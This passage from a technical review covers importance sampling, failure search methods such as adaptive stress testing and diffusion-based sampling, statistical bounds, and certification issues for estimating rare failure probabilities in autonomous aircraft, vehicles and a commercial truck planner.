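SPAIS had the smallest average error in all four tests. On the pendulum, the cross-entropy estimates agreed closely with one another but were about half the true value, because the proposal pushed in only one direction and sampled only one of the two failure modes. This is an example of undercoverage, in which the proposal almost never samples a region that contributes materially to the failure probability. SPAIS learned to push the pendulum in whichever direction it was already leaning. Its normal distribution has only one peak in each state, but the direction in which the pendulum first leans is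 random, so the runs include falls on both sides. On the F-16, SPAIS increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the jet was due to pull up, which delayed the maneuver.

SPAIS's advantage over PG-AIS is less clear than it looks in the table. In the newer comparison, SPAIS had an average absolute error of 6% and PG-AIS had 47%, but the PG-AIS figure looks like the result for a single proposal. Corso and colleagues had earlier reported an error of 10% with two proposals, on what appears to be the same pendulum with the same failure probability and number of runs.

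The formula N ≈ 1/(μσ²) converts the spread of SPAIS's estimates, σ, into the number of direct Monte Carlo runs that would give the same spread. The last three columns below are calculated from the published figures; Delecki and colleagues did not report them.

| Test | μ | Disturbances per run | Direct runs for the same spread | Reduction in runs | Error in the reference μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
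| Pendulum | 1.96×10^-5 | 20 | 14 million | 280 times | 7% |
| Crosswalk | 5.90×10^-5 | 500 | 1.0 million | 20 times | 4% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23×10^-5 | 40 | 620,000 | 12 times | 7% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 6.59×10^-5 | 1,200 | 1.5 million | 30 times | 4% |

These reductions are rough. Each spread was estimated from only ten trials, so the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from a third of the listed one to twice as large. The calculation also ignores bias, though SPAIS shows little sign of any, since its average errors are about as large as the 4 to 7% errors in the reference values. Those values came from 10^7 direct runs, which contained only about 200 to 660 failures.

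The F-16 problem has thirty times as many disturbances as the aircraft encounter and a larger saving, so savings don't simply shrink as the number of disturbances grows. But all four failure probabilities are near 10^-5, which direct simulation can still estimate for comparison, and it isn't clear how SPAIS would perform at 10^-9. Yang and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as 10^-9 in language models, for events whose probabilities they could establish independently. Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model with altered parameters, which picks each word fragment based on the text so far. In their most verifiable tests, for events with probabilities between 10^-7 and 10^-9, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct Monte Carlo, including training. Its estimates were still crude. In the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged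 a factor of about 16.

### Normalizing flows

Kruse and colleagues use normalizing flows to simplify the distribution of outcomes instead of splitting the problem into steps. They train a flow on simulated outcomes, such as the 12 variables that describe an F-16's state, to map their distribution onto a standard normal one. Then they enclose examples of failure in ellipsoids and run the cross-entropy method in the simpler space. The errors in the estimated failure probabilities were +46% for a small robot, −4% for a drifting racecar and −61% for the F-16, compared with −92%, −96% and −100% without the flow. The improvement is large, but training the flows took 100,000, 500,000 and a million simulations, and the failure probabilities of 0.4 to 0.7% were high enough to estimate from those simulations directly. Counting the failures in them would have given estimates within about 4%, 2% and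 1.5%. The flow is more likely to be worthwhile when engineers reuse it for several definitions of failure, including ones too rare to count in the training runs.

### Searching for failures in a commercial truck planner

All these tests used fairly simple simulated systems. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026), Kochenderfer's group and the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics tested Torc's commercial planner, the software that decides how the truck drives. They used two methods to search for failures in a simulated highway scenario where another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane and noise disturbs the truck's perception of that vehicle's position.

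Adaptive stress testing (AST) trains a reinforcement learning agent to choose the noise at every step. The agent's reward for each step is log p(x), so less probable noise earns a lower reward. A run that ends without a collision receives a large penalty, which grows with the closest distance between the vehicles. The total reward is therefore highest for the collision with the most probable noise, which makes AST a form of most-likely failure analysis.

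Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) is designed to reproduce the whole failure distribution. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into data by removing the noise in small steps, to generate complete disturbance trajectories. The tester can request a trajectory that brings the system within a given distance of failure. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) train the model in rounds. In each round, they request trajectories at distances between the current threshold and failure, simulate them, tighten the threshold to keep the most dangerous fraction, and retrain the model on all the runs that pass.

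One of their tests used a lunar lander with 400 disturbances and a failure probability of 5.6×10^-7. Collecting a reference sample of failures took two billion direct runs. After training, 91% of AST's runs ended in failure, but they came close to only 3% of the reference failures. DiFS failed in 67% of its runs and covered 88% of the reference failures. The cross-entropy method found no failures. In one driving scenario in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the cross-entropy method sampled too few of the common failures and too many of a rare one.

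For the truck, Warner and colleagues specified the noise instead of measuring it, using a normal distribution that widens with distance. They treated this distribution as an upper limit on the errors of an acceptable sensor. Under this noise, a simple car-following model crashed in 40.1% of runs, while Torc's planner had no collisions in 2,000 direct Monte Carlo runs. Each search method had 1,000 training runs, then 300 evaluation runs. The truck collided in 94.6% of the AST runs and 3.1% of the DiFS runs.

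The algorithms had learned to choose noise that causes collisions, so neither percentage is a failure probability. The study doesn't reweight the collisions or estimate μ. By the 3/N rule, the 2,000 direct runs imply that the collision probability in this scenario is at most about 0.15% with 95% confidence, if the sensor noise follows the assumed distribution. Estimating μ from the DiFS collisions would require the probability with which the diffusion model generates each trajectory, which DiFS doesn't calculate.

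AST achieved its high collision rate with less likely noise than DiFS. The average log-probability of the noise was −2,870 for AST and −1,491 for DiFS. If these averages are directly comparable, a typical DiFS trajectory has a probability density about 10^600 times higher, although some of the gap may come from differences in how long the runs lasted before the collision. AST is meant to find the most likely failure, but it evidently didn't here. Warner and colleagues noticed that its agent pushed the perceived position to the right before the collision, although only a push to the left was needed to cause the crash.

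The AST failures were also repetitive. A statistical analysis sorted 300 of them into three clusters, and replaying the typical noise from each cluster caused collisions in every scenario tried, which helps engineers reproduce a fault. Warner and colleagues describe the DiFS failures as more diverse, which fits the lunar lander results, but they didn't run the cluster analysis on them, and the 300 evaluation runs contained only nine collisions. In four of the nine, the truck couldn't have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. They classed the other five as planner failures.

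## Checking an estimate before relying on it for certification

The cross-entropy estimates for the pendulum agreed closely with one another but were about half the true value. An example with one input shows how this happens. Suppose the disturbance x has a standard normal distribution and the system fails when x is above 4 or below −4. The true failure probability is 6.3×10^-5, half of it on each side. The tester draws 10,000 runs from a normal distribution centered at 4, which worked well when the system failed only above 4.

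The estimate comes out at about 3.2×10^-5, half the true value, with a reported standard error of about 2%. The method is still unbiased. About one run in 1.6×10^15 falls below −4, and these runs have an average weight of about 5×10^10. Over enough repetitions they would make up for the missing half, but they are too rare to appear in any real test.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove a more general version of this result, in which the missed failure region can be more likely than the one found. For example, if the system fails above 4 or below −3, the true probability is 1.4×10^-3, but the same proposal gives about 3.2×10^-5, which is 44 times too low.

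The problem also appeared in experiments. In a test with two inputs, the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution gave estimates about 50% too low, usually with a reported relative error under 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30 to 40% too low. A mixture of two normal distributions did well on that test, but even mixtures of 75 gave estimates that were too low when the failures lay outside a sphere in five dimensions, so that every direction was equally dangerous.

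A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², calculated here from the weights of the failing runs. It is roughly the number of equally weighted failures that would be as informative as the weighted ones. In the example, about 5,000 runs fail and the effective sample size is about 1,800, which looks adequate. The effective sample size describes only the weights of the runs that occurred, so Yang and colleagues call it a diagnostic of observed stability.

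No other statistic calculated from these 10,000 runs would do better, because the runs would look exactly the same if the system failed only above 4, when the estimate would be right. Yang and colleagues describe the same problem in language-model agents, where a proposal can make a harmful event common but still rarely or never generate many of the word sequences that lead to it.

### Looking for missed failures

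Testers can restart the search for a proposal several times from different starting points. If there are two failure regions and each restart is equally likely to end in either one, five restarts have a 94% chance of finding both. But if a restart finds the second region only one time in ten, ten restarts will miss it 35% of the time.

The tester also has to compare the failures, not just the estimates. In the example, every restart gives about 3.2×10^-5 whichever side it finds, so the estimates agree and their average is also about 3.2×10^-5.

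A tester who knows about both regions can solve the problem by sampling from a mixture, with half the runs drawn from a normal distribution centered at −4 and half from one centered at 4. Each run's weight must be p divided by the density of the whole mixture. Dividing by the density of only the component that produced the run would, in practice, bring back the factor-of-two error. Weighted correctly, the mixture needs about 450 runs for a relative error of 10%, the same as in the one-sided problem.

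Defensive importance sampling gives some protection against failure regions that nobody has found. It draws a fraction α of the runs from the learned proposal and the rest from the disturbance model p, so no weight can exceed 1/(1−α). With α = 0.9, the largest possible weight is 10, and the method never needs more than about ten times as many runs as direct Monte Carlo.

That limits the damage from a bad proposal but often doesn't reveal it. Suppose the learned proposal is centered at 4 and supplies 9,000 of 10,000 runs. The chance that any of the other 1,000 falls below −4 is about 3%. If one does, the estimate rises by 10/10,000, or 10^-3, and that increase alone is sixteen times the true failure probability. The tester could at least tell from the jump that something is wrong.

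In *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, Gao and Karniadakis (2025) instead add a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces extreme inputs much more often, and gradually reduce its share during the search. In the example, even a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 would put about 160 runs below −4 if it supplied 1,000 of the 10,000 runs. With hundreds of inputs, though, a wide distribution is much less likely to hit any particular failure region.

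### Statistical guarantees

Arief and colleagues give up on estimating μ exactly and calculate an upper bound. They assume that the failure region is orthogonally monotone, which means that if a set of disturbances causes a failure, making any of them more extreme also causes one. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect failing and safe runs with any rare-event method, including one that might miss a failure mode.
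2. For each safe run, mark every less extreme combination of disturbances as safe too. Treat everything else as a possible failure.
3. Train a neural network to draw a simpler boundary, and adjust it until the region it classifies as safe lies entirely inside the region marked in step 2.
4. Find the locally most likely points of the enlarged failure region, center one component of a mixture on each, and estimate the region's probability by importance sampling.

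The enlarged region contains every true failure, so the region's probability is at least μ. The proof also requires a known disturbance model with light tails, such as a normal distribution. In a car-following test with 15 inputs, Arief and colleagues needed about 1,000 runs, or 400 seconds, to check whether the crash probability was below 10^-8. They estimated that direct Monte Carlo would take 3.7 months. The relative error of about 1% is the sampling error of the bound, not its distance from the true probability.

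The monotonicity assumption seems reasonable when a car follows another that may brake hard. Arief and colleagues checked it by plotting crashes for pairs of inputs, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. The assumption is much less plausible for aircraft encounters, where an intruder climbing at 1,000 feet per minute might cause a collision while one climbing at 2,000 passes safely overhead. In *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, a talk he gave after joining SISL, Arief (2025) said that the bound can be loose with many inputs and that it may be hard to guarantee that the enlarged region contains every failure. He recommends the method when an upper bound is enough.

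A more recent bound makes no assumption about the shape of the failure region. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use defensive importance sampling and prove that, with probability at least 1−β,

μ ≤ μ̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N−1)(1−α))

where V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. The theorem requires independent runs and densities that the tester can calculate. It holds for any finite number of runs, and a good proposal makes V small.

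The last term in Dietrich and colleagues' bound doesn't depend on how good the proposal is. With α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, it is about 17/N, where N is the number of runs, so supporting a claim that the failure probability is below 10^-9 takes at least 17 billion runs. Direct Monte Carlo can support the same claim with three billion runs if none of them fails. With an ideal proposal, the new bound becomes tighter than the direct one roughly when a direct test of the same size would contain more than 100 failures. In an adaptive cruise control test, the gap between the new bound and the true probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with about 1/√N for direct sampling.

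This bound can't reach very small probabilities without many runs. If the learned proposal completely misses a failure region of probability m, only the runs drawn from p can find it, so each run has a (1−α)m chance of doing so. After N runs, the tester therefore can't rule out a missed region with a probability below about 3/((1−α)N). To do better, the tester has to assume something about where the failures lie, as Arief and colleagues do.

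### Errors in the disturbance model

All these methods estimate μ for whatever disturbance model the tester supplies. Suppose the system fails only when x is above 4, but the true standard deviation of x is 1.1 instead of 1. Failures are then about 4.4 times as likely as estimated. More simulations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. The same mistake in the standard deviation matters more when failures are rarer. If the system fails only when x is above 6, which has a probability of about 10^-9 under the original model, failures are about 25 times as likely as estimated.

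The tester can easily check how sensitive an estimate is to such errors by replacing p with the wider distribution in the weights and recalculating the estimate from the same runs. This works as long as the proposal also covers the failures that are likely under the new model.

Finding the right distribution is harder. About 5,000 independent measurements are enough to estimate the standard deviation of a normal distribution to within roughly 1%. But if x is standard normal, those measurements have only a 15% chance of including even one value above 4. The data therefore provide little information about the part of the distribution that causes the failures, and its shape there remains an assumption.

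One response is to learn the disturbance model from operational data, as Kochenderfer did with radar tracks and as Moss and colleagues suggest for the runway detector. A learned model can give a realistic failure probability, but it describes the traffic and conditions at the time of recording, and these may change.

The other response is to set an upper limit on noise that the sensor must meet, as in the Torc study. Warner and colleagues therefore did not have to measure the noise of a particular sensor. Such measurements are expensive and specific to each hardware configuration. They argue that a sensor within the limit should be at least as safe as the simulations suggest.

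This argument assumes that smaller errors are always safer, but a small error that persists can matter more than larger errors that average out. Suppose the limit allows independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 at each step. The average error over ten steps then has a standard deviation of about 0.32. If a real sensor's error has a standard deviation of only 0.5 but stays the same for all ten steps, the average also has a standard deviation of 0.5. The sensor meets the limit at every step but may still mislead the planner more. A useful requirement would therefore limit how long errors persist and how often extreme ones occur, as well as their typical size.

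An upper limit makes the most sense for parts the manufacturer controls, such as sensors. Nobody can write a specification for how other pilots and drivers behave, so that part of the model has to come from data.

### Errors in the simulator

The simulator can also be wrong. An image detector may respond differently to real runways than to rendered ones, and importance sampling can make this worse by concentrating the runs in unusual conditions where nobody has checked the simulator. Moss and colleagues propose repeating a representative set of tests that are safe to fly in a real aircraft and comparing the results with the simulator's.

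The number of flights limits what such a comparison can show. If the simulator and the aircraft agree on 100 representative tests, the 3/N rule gives 95% confidence that they disagree on at most about 3% of such cases. But the estimated failure probability of the runway detector was only 0.58%, so a 3% disagreement rate could still mean a large error in that estimate. Lowering the limit to 0.58% would take about 500 tests without a disagreement.

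Including many cases where the simulator predicts a failure would help. Some of these are safe to fly because a pilot can land normally even if the detector misses the runway. This makes the proposal more practical for a perception component than for a collision avoidance system, whose most informative tests would be near-collisions.

### Can testing demonstrate ultra-high reliability?

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate the reliability that aircraft software needs. They considered a system with a failure probability of 10^-9 in a ten-hour mission, which would run for an average of 10^10 hours before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years, and even 10,000 copies running at once would take 114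 years to produce a single failure.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument in the same year, using Bayesian statistics. Suppose an observer has no initial opinion about a system's failure rate, represented by a uniform prior, and then sees the system run for t hours without failing. The chance that it survives another t hours is t/(t+t), or one half. A thousand hours without failure is therefore weak evidence that the system will survive the next thousand, and almost no evidence that it will survive the next billion.

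Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. One is for developers to fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after developers removed the first bug and 0.0008 after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after they removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

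The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in 10^12 executions. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that shared failures are rare enough would again take an impractical amount of testing.

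The best objection to these calculations is that they assume tests run in real time under ordinary conditions. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.1 million years to 16 days. They set this exception aside because flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second.

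Quantifying the reliability of a collision avoidance system seems more feasible with encounter simulation. If the system can cause a collision only during an encounter, and encounters happen once in a thousand hours, a target of 10^-9 per hour becomes 10^-6 per encounter. Three million simulated encounters without such a collision would support that target with 95% confidence. At one second per run, they would take 50 minutes on 1,000 processors. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts that it is practical in every case.

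This reply solves the problem of the number of runs, but the claim now depends on the encounter rate, the tails of the disturbance model and the simulator all being accurate enough. It also assumes that the system fails only during encounters and that its failures don't depend on how long the software has been running. If each simulation starts with freshly initialized software, it will never show a fault that appears only after 200 hours of continuous operation. Butler and Finelli note that when the failure probability changes during a mission, testers have to sample the system's state at each stage, which takes even more testing.

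Their warning about extrapolation applies here too. Experiments can refute a reliability model at moderate failure rates, but they can't confirm it at extremely low ones. Trusting a SPAIS estimate of 10^-9 because the method did well near 10^-5 means assuming that nothing important changes in between.

### Use in certification

Xwing used the runway analysis in its FAA certification work alongside the usual procedures under DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance for airborne software. DO-178C focuses on how developers specify, review and test their code, not on a measured failure probability. Xwing's use of the analysis doesn't show that the FAA accepted a simulated failure probability as proof of compliance.

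Ashmore, who worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, says standards are unlikely to make measuring software reliability an explicit objective, because it won't be practical in every case. Where developers could measure it, he says, they may miss opportunities to reduce risk if they merely follow the standard.

A safety case would also have to turn the runway estimate, which is per image, into a probability for a whole landing. The detector's failures cluster at particular angles and distances, so one miss makes another more likely. Calculating the chance of ten misses in a row as (5.8×10^-3)^10, or about 4×10^-23, would wrongly treat the misses as independent, the same mistake as assuming that separately written programs fail independently. Avoiding it requires simulating whole landings.

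### A checklist for a reported estimate

- Convert the estimate to the unit of the safety requirement, and include the uncertainty in the conversion rate.
- Look at the failures as well as the number. Check whether separate searches found the same failure modes and whether the final proposal covers all of them.
- Relax the definition of failure until failures are common enough to count, then compare the method with direct Monte Carlo. Agreement is encouraging but doesn't rule out a missed mode at the real threshold.
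- If the estimate comes with a guarantee, find out what it assumes about the failure region and whether anyone has tested that assumption.
- Recalculate the estimate with disturbances 10% larger. If the system then fails the requirement, the case depends on knowing the disturbance model very accurately.
- Ask how many real tests the developers compared with the simulator, and how many of those were predicted failures.
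- Make sure that the tested software is the version going into service.
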